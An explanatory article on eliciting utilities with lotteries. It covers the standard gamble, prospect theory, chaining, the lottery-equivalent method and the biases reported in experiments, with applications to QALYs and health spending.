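# Eliciting utilities with lotteries: the standard gamble, lottery equivalents, and the biases from reference points and extreme attribute levels

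## Utilities, lotteries and the two theories used to read the answers

Utility elicitation measures how good or bad a person finds an outcome by asking questions about gambles. In most of the research the outcome is a state of health, such as living with severe arthritis, but it may also be a sum of money or a holiday. The person compares a sure outcome with a gamble (the standard gamble) or one gamble with another, and the researcher looks for the point at which the person finds both options equally good. To turn that answer into a utility, the researcher needs a theory of how people value gambles. The usual choice is expected utility, which took its modern form in the 1940s. Its main rival is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put forward in 1979. The two theories can give quite different utilities for the same answer.

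### From a ranking to a number

If a person ranks outcomes from worst to best, an analyst can tell which they would choose when the outcomes are certain. When the outcomes are uncertain, the analyst also needs to know how far apart they lie. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two coin tosses. The first leads to outcomes that a person has numbered 2 and 4, and the second to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first toss. But if the numbers show only order, the best outcome could just as well be numbered 10 instead of 5, which would raise the second toss's average to 5 and favour it instead.

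The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, used lotteries to get at those distances. A lottery here is just a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Take someone who would rather visit Cardiff than Bangkok, and Bangkok than Amsterdam. Offer this person a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery that leads to Cardiff or else to Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff. If the person stops caring which option they get when that chance reaches 3/4, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1:

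u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75

Someone who would swap Bangkok for a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff evidently thinks Bangkok is hardly better than Amsterdam, and the same calculation gives Bangkok a utility of 0.1 or less.

All of this assumes that a lottery is worth its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Without this assumption, we can't infer a utility from the stated probability of 3/4.

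### The independence axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions. Three of these are that the person can compare any two lotteries (completeness), that the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity), and that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is equally good (continuity). People will accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill, though they sometimes object to continuity when the worse outcome is death because it seems that no risk of dying could be worth $10.

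The fourth condition, independence, causes the most trouble. It requires that if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, that shared part should not affect which lottery a person prefers. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. In the version below, somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

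| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so by independence it should not affect which one a person prefers. Without that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should then prefer C to D, but many people choose A in the first choice and D in the second.

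No set of utilities can produce that pair of choices. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, choosing A over B requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and choosing D over C requires the reverse. The usual explanation is that A is the only lottery in the table with a guaranteed payment, and people give extra weight to sure outcomes, which researchers call the certainty effect. This effect is a problem for measuring utilities by comparing a sure outcome with a gamble.

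### Death at 0, full health at 1

The lottery question only determines where Bangkok lies between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The analyst is free to choose the values of the two end points. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise give different but equally valid numbers for the same temperature.

Because of this freedom, the answers can't show whether one person cares more than another. Two people may give identical answers even though one longs for Cardiff and the other finds all three cities dull. Averaging utilities over a group, as health researchers routinely do, therefore requires the further assumption that the distance between the end points counts the same for everybody.

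Health researchers set the utility of full health at 1 and of death at 0. In *The construction of standard gamble utilities*, for instance, van Osch and Stiggelbout (2007) gave "optimal health" the value 1 and "death within a week" the value 0. The utility of an arthritis state was the chance of optimal health at which a respondent found the gamble and the arthritis equally good. A state that someone considers worse than death gets a negative utility.

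These utilities are used to calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which combine length and quality of life in one figure by multiplying the years lived in a state by the utility of that state. Ten years at a utility of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs. This calculation assumes that twice as many years in a state are worth twice as much. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) describes the QALY model as the most widely used in medical decision analysis, but adds that it has little empirical support.

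Public bodies use QALYs to decide how to spend money. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, and in 2026 it raised its standard threshold to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY gained. Suppose a treatment costs £30,000 more than current care and restores patients to full health for four years, after which their health is the same as it would have been anyway. If the untreated illness has a utility of 0.75, and later years count as much as earlier ones, the gain is 4 × 0.25 = 1 QALY, at £30,000 per QALY, which is within the range. If a biased question had put the utility 0.1 too high, at 0.85, the gain would be 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 QALYs, at £50,000 per QALY, which is well above the range.

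The same error overstates the benefit of treatments that prolong life without relieving the illness. A drug that gives patients four more years of life in that illness would seem to yield 3.4 QALYs when it really yields 3. So utilities that are too high for an illness tend to shift spending from relieving it to prolonging life with it.

Some utilities in such calculations don't come from lotteries. NICE prefers utilities from the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on five areas of daily life, scored using the general public's judgements of health states. Van Osch and Stiggelbout used public EQ-5D valuations from time trade-offs, in which people give up years of life instead of taking a risk. But researchers have often treated the standard gamble as the gold standard because it involves risk and is based on expected utility.

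### A norm and a description

Expected utility can be a norm for how people ought to choose or a description of how they do choose. Many researchers on utility measurement accept it as a norm but reject it as a description. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, took expected utility to be the dominant norm and said that none of its rivals was yet ready for use in giving advice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, reported general agreement that the theory does not describe individual choice adequately.

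Utility elicitation needs both a normative theory, to make recommendations, and a descriptive theory, to interpret people's answers. Suppose a doctor wants to help a patient decide about an operation. The patient is happy to go by expected utility, so the doctor asks a lottery question to find the patient's utilities. The answer will reflect any dread of loss or misjudgement of small risks that the patient brings to gambles. If the doctor interprets it as though the patient perfectly maximised expected utility, that dread or misjudgement will distort the estimated utilities and therefore the recommendation. As Wakker and Deneffe note, eliciting utilities is a descriptive activity, even when the purpose is to advise.

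The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) covers challenges to expected utility as a norm, including the view that a reasonable person may be more averse to risk than the theory permits. Many people also see nothing irrational in choosing A and then D in Allais's problem. If they are right, some of what looks like distortion in an answer to a lottery question may be a considered attitude to risk.

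### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed prospect theory as a description of how people choose and did not claim that people should choose that way. Most later work uses their 1992 version, which extended the theory to gambles with any number of outcomes. It differs from expected utility in the following ways.

People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which may be their present situation or something the question suggests to them. A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Its strength is written λ (lambda), where λ = 1 means no loss aversion. People also treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, so a probability p enters the valuation as a weight w(p). The weights may differ for gains (w⁺) and losses (w⁻).

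Now take a mixed gamble, one with a good outcome above the reference point, at probability p, and a bad outcome below it. In the notation of Bleichrodt and colleagues its value is:

V = U(ref) + w⁺(p) × [U(good) − U(ref)] − λ × w⁻(1 − p) × [U(ref) − U(bad)]

The person starts from the reference point, adds the weighted gain, and subtracts the weighted loss multiplied by λ. If λ is 1 and the weights equal the probabilities, the reference point cancels and the formula reduces to expected utility, p × U(good) + (1 − p) × U(bad). If both outcomes are gains, λ drops out and only the weighting differs from expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman had built loss aversion into the value of the outcomes, but Bleichrodt and colleagues keep it separate so that U can represent the same underlying utility wherever the reference point is. The doctor in the example wanted to find this U.

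For the weights, Tversky and Kahneman proposed a function with a single parameter, γ (gamma):

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. For γ between about 0.27 and 1, the curve is an inverted S, meaning that people overweight small probabilities and underweight middling and large ones. Below about 0.27, the weight no longer always rises with the probability. Their median estimates were γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses and λ = 2.25. At γ = 0.61, a 10% chance is weighted as about 19%, a 50% chance as 42%, and a 90% chance as 71%. The switch from overweighting to underweighting occurs at a probability between 0.30 and 0.40.

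The two theories can predict opposite choices. Suppose a woman has an illness whose utility, to her, is 0.7, and she takes her present state as the reference point. She is offered a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Under expected utility the treatment is worth 0.9, so she should accept. Under prospect theory with the 1992 estimates, the gain adds 0.71 × 0.3, or about 0.214, and the loss subtracts 2.25 × 0.17 × 0.7, or about 0.268. The treatment is then worth 0.646, less than the 0.7 she already has, so she declines. An analyst who assumed expected utility would conclude from her refusal that the illness has a utility above 0.9. She would accept the treatment if only loss aversion or only probability weighting affected her choice.

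Those numbers come from only 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles for money. The value of λ has held up reasonably well. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles, Brown, Imai and colleagues found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. For probability weighting, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers. Mean sensitivity to probability was 0.68, where 1 means no distortion, so the inverted S does appear on average. But the estimates varied enormously between studies, and recorded features of the studies explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. The best predictor of the results was the method of asking, which should not matter under the theory. Around 95% of the estimates came from gambles for real or imaginary money. Applying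 the 1992 parameters to gambles over illness and death is therefore a large extrapolation.

There is also some doubt about the 1992 version's assumption that the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, changed the ranks in gambles with three outcomes and found that the relative weights moved by at most 3%, where standard estimates for the same subjects implied 20% to 40%. This is only a limited problem for utility elicitation, because the usual questions involve gambles with two outcomes, and the formula above for mixed gambles of that sort does not depend on ranks. Bernheim and Sprenger's explanation may matter more. They suggest that people dislike complexity and prefer gambles with fewer possible outcomes. The certainty effect would be a special case, since a sure option has only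 one outcome.

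## The standard gamble and where its answers disagree

Researchers can set up a standard gamble in several ways. These give different utilities, although under expected utility they should all give the same one. The differences are too regular to be explained by careless answers.

### An interview, step by step

De Boer, Stalmeier and colleagues (2002), in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, interviewed 48 patients who had had surgery for oesophageal cancer in the previous year. Each patient heard descriptions of seven possible outcomes of such surgery, ranging from a disease-free recovery to a tumour that surgeons cannot remove. The patient's current health was the eighth state.

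For each health state, the interviewer used a "chance board" to present a choice between living in that state for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of perfect health and 1 − p of death within a week. The interviewer started with a 100% chance of perfect health, moved to 0%, then 95%, and kept switching between high and low chances until the patient found the two options equally good. Researchers call this a "ping-pong" search. The first two questions have obvious answers, so the interviewer can also use them to check whether the patient understands the task. The search closes in from both ends, so the interviewer doesn't lead the patient steadily down from 100%.

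Suppose a patient takes the gamble at 90%, turns it down at 80%, and can't decide at 85%. With perfect health at 1 and death at 0, the utility of the state is that probability, 0.85.

When Oliver (2003) piloted his questions for *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, he found that some people struggle with the idea of indifference. He instead asked for the lowest chance of success at which a person would accept the treatment, and treated that as the indifference point.

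The patients' average utilities ranged from 0.34 for the tumour that surgeons cannot remove to 0.97 for their own health. They had also rated each state by marking a line from "worst imaginable health" to "perfect health", and on that scale they put their own health at only 0.77. They evidently thought their health could be much better, but on average they would accept only a 3% risk of death for perfect health. De Boer and colleagues suggested that patients either dislike taking risks or overestimate small ones.

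### Asking for a probability or for a sure amount

A standard gamble has four parts: the sure outcome, the better outcome, the worse outcome and the probability. Morrison (1998), in *The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility*, points out that a researcher can fix any three and ask the person for the fourth. The cancer patients supplied the probability, so their interview used probability equivalence. In certainty equivalence, the person supplies the sure outcome.

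The table uses amounts of money to make the comparison easy to see. Its tasks come from an experiment in Sprenger's *An Endowment Effect for Risk* (2010), but the answers are invented. The utility of $30 is set at 1 and of $0 at 0.

| | Probability equivalence | Certainty equivalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher fixes | A sure $10 | A 50% chance of $30, otherwise $0 |
| The researcher varies | The chance of $30 in the gamble | The sure amount |
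| The person is indifferent at | 50% | $10 |
| Calculation | u($10) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | u($10) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

Health researchers mostly use probability equivalence because an interviewer can't make a case of arthritis worse by a small, known amount, the way they can raise a sum of money by a dollar. Certainty equivalence works better when the outcome is a number, such as years of life.

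### The standard gamble online

Many studies now have no interviewer. For *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) surveyed 302 members of the British public online about the seizures that people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, often have. Patients and clinicians helped write the descriptions. The utilities were for an economic evaluation of a drug to prevent seizures.

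Respondents saw a list of eleven choices on one screen instead of going through the ping-pong search. The sure option was always ten years with a given pattern of seizures, followed by death. The gamble offered either ten years in perfect health or a painless death within a week, and the chance of death changed by ten percentage points from row to row. The software let respondents switch between the options only once, so their answers within a list could not contradict each other.

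The average utility was 0.504 for one seizure a year in which the person stays fully aware, and 0.337 for at least one a week with impaired awareness. The averages fell as the seizures became more frequent or severe, as they should. But the standard deviations were about 0.35, so individual answers covered most of the scale. While 65% of respondents said they fully understood the task, 56% found it at least a little difficult. Robinson and colleagues also warn that a list may draw people towards its middle rows. The list's ten-point steps are also too coarse to distinguish someone who would accept a 2% risk of death from someone who would accept 8%.

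### Why death makes a poor failure outcome

The coarse steps matter most for mild conditions. Hardly anyone would risk death to be rid of hay fever, so answers for such conditions cluster just below 1. Lalonde, Clarke and colleagues compared 39 healthy people, 35 people on diets for abnormal blood fats, and 30 patients with angina, which is chest pain from heart disease. The two patient groups gave lower scores than the healthy group on a rating scale and in a time trade-off. On the standard gamble, the researchers detected no difference, because nearly everyone scored at or near the maximum.

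Temporary conditions raise a further problem. *Patients' Utilities for Cancer Treatments* (Jansen, Stiggelbout and colleagues, 1998) explains that the usual question is about a chronic state that ends in death. A seizure, however, is over within minutes. Someone with thirty years to live who considers a day with a seizure completely worthless would gain one day in about 11,000 by avoiding it, so under the QALY model they should accept a risk of death of about 1 in 11,000 at most. People can't be expected to weigh up such a small risk, and a board with 5% steps couldn't record their answer.

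Chaining gets round this by replacing death with a less drastic failure outcome. Call the state of interest Q, and choose a state R that is worse than Q but better than death. The researcher asks about R in the usual way, with full health and death in the gamble. Say the person is indifferent at a 40% chance of full health, so u(R) = 0.4. Next, the person compares Q for certain with a gamble that gives full health with probability p and R with probability 1 − p. Under expected utility, indifference means:

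u(Q) = p × u(full health) + (1 − p) × u(R)

Since full health has a utility of 1, this becomes:

u(Q) = p + (1 − p) × u(R)

If the person is indifferent at p = 0.7, then u(Q) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, and the person never had to weigh Q directly against death.

Robinson and colleagues used chaining to value a single day with a seizure. Their state R, described using the EQ-5D questionnaire, included an inability to wash or dress, severe difficulty with walking and usual activities, and moderate pain and anxiety. Respondents gave R an average utility of 0.318. The chained averages were 0.607 for a day with a seizure in which the person stays aware, 0.593 for one with impaired awareness, and 0.522 for one with a tonic-clonic seizure, in which the person loses consciousness and convulses.

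These figures depend heavily on the value of R. For a respondent with the average utilities, 0.522 corresponds to p of about 0.30. The British scoring system for the EQ-5D gave the same state R a value of 0.100, with which the same answer would have produced 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.100 = 0.37. The calculation also applies a utility elicited for ten years in state R to one day in that state.

Wang, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, used chained standard gambles in face-to-face interviews with 40 women who were considering or undergoing breast reconstruction after a mastectomy. Each woman had nine cards with photographs and descriptions: four results of reconstruction with implants, four of reconstruction with the patient's own tissue, and one of no reconstruction. She compared each outcome in between with a gamble between her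 favourite and her least favourite, then compared her least favourite with a gamble between her favourite and death. The interviewer lowered the chance of the favourite from 100% until the woman preferred the sure outcome, so the search only ran downwards.

The median utilities ranged from 0.99 for an excellent result with implants to 0.86 for no reconstruction. A utility of 1 means the woman's favourite outcome on the cards, not full health. A utility of 0.86 implies that she would accept a 14% risk of immediate death to get her favourite outcome. One woman's answers put no reconstruction as low as 0.10. Chaining doesn't reliably spread out the answers either. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0.86, the others have to fit between 0.86 and 1, and in the study by Lalonde and colleagues the chained scores bunched near the maximum just like the direct ones.

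### Probability equivalence against certainty equivalence

Suppose someone finds a sure $10 as good as a 50% chance of $30. A researcher then reverses the question and asks which sure amount is as good as that gamble. The only consistent answer is $10. If the person says $14, they have valued the same gamble at both $10 and $14, even though they would rather have $14 than $10.

The utilities disagree too. The first answer gives u($10) = 0.5. The second gives u($14) = 0.5, so u($10) must be lower than 0.5. Probability equivalence therefore gives the higher utility for $10.

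Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, built an experiment on this check. Each participant answered a question in one form, and their answer became a fixed value in a later question in the other form. Two groups considered gains and two considered losses. In each pair, one group began by stating probabilities and the other by stating sure amounts. Every group answered four pairs of questions, giving 16 comparisons. According to Morrison, participants were less averse to risk when stating sure amounts in all 16, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The size of the difference varied considerably with the person's initial attitude to risk and between gains and losses.

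Hershey and Schoemaker examined whether random error could explain the disagreement, since a mistake in the first answer carries over into the second question. Suppose a person's true answer is 50% but they say 60% by mistake. The follow-up gamble is then better than it should be, so they will name more than $10 for it. If they say 40% by mistake, they will name less. Such mistakes distort individual results, but they should push some people's second answers up and other people's down. Hershey and Schoemaker concluded that random error can create a bias, but not the kind they had found.

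The result is hard to explain with expected utility, and probability weighting can't explain it by itself either, because a person would give a 50% chance the same weight in both questions. Hershey and Schoemaker preferred the explanation that the reference point shifts when people have to state a probability.

Sprenger's experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. He assigned sessions of students at the University of California, San Diego, to one form or the other, 136 students in all, and paid each student for one randomly chosen decision. He analysed the answers of the 122 who never switched back and forth within a list. Answers in the certainty form were close to risk neutral, meaning that students valued a gamble at about its average payout. In the probability form most answers were risk averse, and the odds of a risk-averse answer were three to four times as high as in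 the certainty form. On a straight-line scale from $0 to $30, $15 has a utility of 0.5. Its estimated utility was about 0.5 in the certainty form and higher in the probability form. Sprenger found the same gap among another 76 students who each answered both forms.

### Chained values against direct ones

Under expected utility, chaining should give the same utility as a direct question. In the example above, the person valued R as highly as a gamble with a 40% chance of full health and a 60% chance of death. By the independence axiom, that gamble can replace R in the gamble for Q without making it better or worse. The person would then have a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 82% chance of full health and a 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% chance of death. A direct question about Q uses the same kind of gamble, between full health and death, so the direct answer should be 82%. If the person says 75%, at least one of the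 two utilities must be wrong.

Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues (1982), in *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine*, reported an early case in which chained values were higher than direct ones. Oliver lists four later studies, from 1995 to 2001, with the same kind of inconsistency.

The largest set of figures comes from a road injury survey of 414 randomly sampled people, which Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes carried out in 1991 for the UK Department of Transport. Morrison compared each person's direct and chained values. For a permanent injury, the direct value, from a gamble between normal health and death, averaged 0.846. The chained value, from a gamble whose failure outcome was a more serious injury valued in a separate gamble, averaged 0.939. The chained value was higher for 210 people, lower for 35, and the same for 146. Morrison also compared longer chains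 of three or four gambles. An extra gamble raised the average in all eight comparisons, though by at most 0.03 for temporary injuries.

A rise from 0.846 to 0.939 cuts the benefit of preventing the injury from 0.154 to 0.061. A road-safety measure that prevents such injuries would therefore seem to do 40% as much good, only because the researchers chose a different failure outcome.

Random mistakes are an unlikely explanation for a split of 210 to 35. The chaining formula is linear in each of the two answers, so independent mistakes in either direction would cancel out over a large sample, except near the top of the scale. A person whose true value is 0.99 can err far downwards but hardly at all upwards, which lowers the direct average. Chaining reduces this effect because it multiplies a mistake in p by 1 − u(R). That could account for part of the small gaps for temporary injuries, where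 direct averages were already 0.941, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the permanent injury.

Oliver's own experiment involved 30 students and graduates in London. The outcomes were 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 more years in full health, so there was no description of an illness to misread. When Oliver replaced immediate death with a longer life as the failure outcome, the chained values were significantly higher than the direct ones in three of four tests. When he chained in the other direction, replacing the success outcome of 40 years with 20 or 30 years, none of the three tests showed a significant difference. For example, the direct median for 10 years was 0.75, and both chained medians were 0.77. With so few people, a real difference could have gone unnoticed, but Oliver reports that earlier health studies had generally found the same contrast. The problem seems to come from changing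 the worst possible outcome, because an error caused merely by combining two answers should appear in both directions.

None of this shows whether the direct or the chained value is closer to the truth, and for one-day states there is usually no direct value to compare. In the seizure study, Robinson and colleagues obtained a chained utility of 0.522 for a day with a tonic-clonic seizure, but a direct utility of only 0.437 for ten years with one such seizure a year, even though nearly all of those days would be free of seizures. The description of the ten years also covered wider effects on daily life, such as worry and social isolation, which may well explain the lower figure. But if chaining inflates utilities, that would also produce a gap in this direction, and the study had no direct question about the single day to separate the two explanations.

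## The lottery-equivalent method: a second gamble in place of the sure outcome

Because the certainty effect can distort both forms of the standard gamble, *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) proposes replacing the sure outcome with a second gamble.

### Three complaints about the older methods

The trouble is easiest to see with certainty equivalents for money, which analysts often elicit by repeatedly halving the utility range. In the procedure that Wakker and Deneffe describe, the person first names the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of the highest or the lowest prize. That amount gets a utility of 0.5 and becomes an outcome in two more even-chance gambles, whose certainty equivalents have utilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

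Suppose a person values every dollar up to $100 equally, so that $50 has a true utility of 0.5 and $66 has 0.66. This person weights probabilities as in the 1992 version of prospect theory, where a 50% chance counts as 42%. They consider $42 for certain as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, so the analyst records u($42) = 0.5. They consider $66 for certain as good as an even chance of $42 or $100, so the analyst records u($66) = 0.75. If the analyst had asked about a 75% chance of $100 instead, the person would have said $57, and the analyst would have recorded u($57) = 0.75.

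*Lottery Equivalents* lists three complaints, and this example illustrates all of them. The utilities depend on which probabilities the analyst uses. Each answer is used in the next question, so a bias in one answer carries into the next and may grow. The range of outcomes and the reference point also keep changing, as the person considers amounts between $0 and $100, then between $42 and $100.

McCord and de Neufville linked the dependence on probabilities to the certainty effect, so they compared gambles only with other gambles. To avoid chaining, they never used one answer in a later question. To control the range and the reference point, they used what they called elementary lotteries throughout. In Wakker and Deneffe's notation, each gamble offers either one prize or zero, and zero stands for the same outcome in every question.

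Their own evidence came from an experiment with only nine people and imaginary money, according to *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010). Utilities elicited with different probabilities below 1 did not differ systematically, but those from questions with a sure amount were consistently higher.

### From two gambles to a utility

Write (q: X2; X3) for a gamble with a chance q of outcome X2 and otherwise X3. In a typical health question, X1 is full health, X2 is the illness of interest and X3 is death. The researcher fixes the stimulus lottery (q: X2; X3), then varies p in the gamble (p: X1; X3) until the person finds the two equally good. Under expected utility:

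q × u(X2) + (1 − q) × u(X3) = p × u(X1) + (1 − p) × u(X3)

Moving the X3 terms to the right-hand side leaves:

q × u(X2) = p × u(X1) + (q − p) × u(X3)

Dividing by q gives the utility of the illness:

u(X2) = [p × u(X1) + (q − p) × u(X3)] / q

With full health at 1 and death at 0, this is simply p/q.

Suppose the stimulus lottery offers a 35% chance of living with a severe illness and a 65% chance of death. The person finds it as good as a lottery with a 17% chance of full health and an 83% chance of death. The utility of the illness is then 0.17/0.35 = 0.49. The person would give up about half of their chance of survival to be healthy if they survive.

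Dividing by q magnifies errors in p. If the person had said 18% instead of 17%, the utility would have been 0.51, so an error of 0.01 in p changes the utility by about 0.03. In a standard gamble, the same error changes it by only 0.01. An answer sheet that goes up in steps of five percentage points would give utilities 0.14 apart at q = 0.35. At q = 0.10, an error of one percentage point changes the utility by 0.1.

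If q is 1, the stimulus lottery is a sure outcome and the formula gives u(X2) = p, as in the standard gamble. No value of p answers the question for a state that someone considers worse than death, since even a 0% chance of full health would be better than the stimulus lottery. The method also works only if respondents will trade some chance of survival for better health, and a substantial number of the 25 respondents in *A qualitative analysis of the lottery equivalents method* refused to. Anyone who refuses answers p = q, which implies a utility of 1 however bad the illness is.

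### Versions of the question

The researcher can vary an outcome instead of a probability. For example, a person compares a 50% chance of some amount of money with a 25% chance of $100, where both gambles otherwise pay nothing. If the person is indifferent when the amount is $40, then u($40) = 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 on a scale where u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The researcher chooses the utility in advance, and the person supplies the outcome that has it. Like certainty equivalence, this value version works best when the outcome is a number.

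Some researchers call a question with gambles on both sides a "double lottery". "Risk-risk" questions usually present the two gambles as dangers. For example, a person might choose between a town with a 10 in 1,000 risk of a disabling injury and a town with a smaller risk of death. Residents who avoid the injury or death keep their normal health. The formula still applies, with death as X1 and normal health as X3, giving u(injury) = 1 − p/q. Someone who finds the towns equally good when the risk of death is 2 in 1,000 gives the injury a utility of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, found that the standard gamble gave substantially higher utilities than the risk-risk approach.

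### The common ratio effect

Under expected utility, replacing the sure outcome with a second gamble makes no difference to the measured utility. Suppose a person finds the severe illness for certain as good as a 49% chance of full health, with death otherwise. Now multiply the chances of illness and full health by 0.35, with death making up the rest. The choice is then between a 35% chance of the illness and a 17% chance of full health, which is the lottery-equivalent question above. By the independence axiom, the person should still be indifferent.

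Experiments with money suggest that many people would not be. In a well-known problem from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, people chose between A and B, then between C and D:

| Lottery | Prize | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $3,000 | 100% |
| B | $4,000 | 80% |
| C | $3,000 | 25% |
| D | $4,000 | 20% |

The chances in C and D are a quarter of those in A and B, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. But 80% of the participants chose A and 65% chose D. Researchers call this pattern the common ratio effect.

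Prospect theory can explain the choice of A and then D through probability weighting. With the 1992 parameter for gains, lowering the chance of a prize from 100% to 80% cuts the weight on it by 39%, while lowering the chance from 25% to 20% cuts the weight by only 10%. A person will therefore choose A and then D if $3,000 is worth between about 61% and 90% as much to them as $4,000.

If people treat health in the same way, they demand a higher chance of full health to give up a sure outcome than to give up a risky one, so the standard gamble should yield higher utilities than the lottery-equivalent method.

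### Expected utility near and far from certainty

Andreoni and Sprenger looked for where expected utility fails. They gave 76 students at the University of California, San Diego, gambles between a smaller and a larger prize, such as a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $30. For each gamble, the students stated what chance of the larger prize, with nothing otherwise, would be equally good. Andreoni and Sprenger called this chance an uncertainty equivalent. They used three pairs of prizes and, for each pair, eight chances of the smaller prize from 5% to 100%, making 24 questions. Each student was paid for one randomly chosen decision.

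Expected utility predicts that the answers lie on a straight line. If $10 is half as good as $30, each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of $10 lowers the answer by 5 points, until a sure $10 is as good as a 50% chance of $30. Under prospect theory, the line should bend sharply downwards at the end, because people overweight the last small chance of $30, which disappears when the $10 becomes certain.

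Up to a 75% chance of the smaller prize, the averages lay very close to a straight line, though statistical tests detected slight curvature. Near certainty, the answers for two of the three pairs of prizes bent upwards, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. For $10 and $30, the average answer was about 54% both for a sure $10 and for a 95% chance of $10 with a 5% chance of $30. The gamble never pays less than the sure prize and may pay more, yet 29 students, or 38%, valued the sure prize above the 95% gamble for at least one pair of prizes.

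Some of those 29 may have made a mistake. Students ranked the worse gamble higher in 17.5% of the comparisons between 95% and 100%, versus 4.3% of the comparisons that did not involve certainty. But many of the comparisons without certainty were between gambles that were far apart, where mistakes are less likely. The remaining 62% of students gave answers that fell on a straight line all the way to certainty.

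The same students stated certainty equivalents, and those answers showed the usual inverted S, with γ at 0.73. The distortion was stronger among students who more often preferred the sure prize to a better gamble. Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that much apparent probability weighting is a preference for certainty, which researchers misread because they nearly always ask about sure amounts. If so, removing the sure outcome would remove most of the bias. But their test used small sums of money, and the given gambles always paid something, whereas a lottery-equivalent question about health includes a chance of death in both gambles.

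### A real preference, or noise?

The common ratio effect may partly come from careless or uncertain choices. Suppose u($4,000) = 1 and u($3,000) = 0.84. The expected utilities of A and B are then 0.84 and 0.80, a gap of 0.04, while those of C and D are 0.21 and 0.20, a gap of 0.01. If a person's judgement is equally noisy in both choices, the smaller gap leads to more mistakes. With normally distributed noise, someone who picks A 80% of the time would pick C only 58% of the time. Fewer people would therefore choose C than A, even if everyone's preferences fitted expected utility.

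McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this by asking 900 people online for amounts of money instead of choices. A participant might state the sure amount that is as good as B, and then the amount for which a 25% chance is as good as D. Under expected utility the two amounts are equal, and random errors should largely cancel out. They found no systematic difference. They also gave the same participants ordinary choices and showed that noise could produce the common ratio effect in people who had no common ratio preference.

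Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that under common models of noise the average amounts are biased unless people are exactly risk-neutral. They prefer to check whether the majority switches sides. In the example above, noise reduces the share choosing C from 80% to 58% but can't reduce it below half, yet only 35% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose C. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% pass this stricter test for the common ratio effect and 7% show a majority switching the other way. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%.

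McGranaghan and colleagues had also shown that most of the 143 experiments are compatible with expected utility if one allows very general forms of noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that such a lenient standard hardly ever rejects anything. When they simulated choices by people who followed prospect theory, the lenient standard rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

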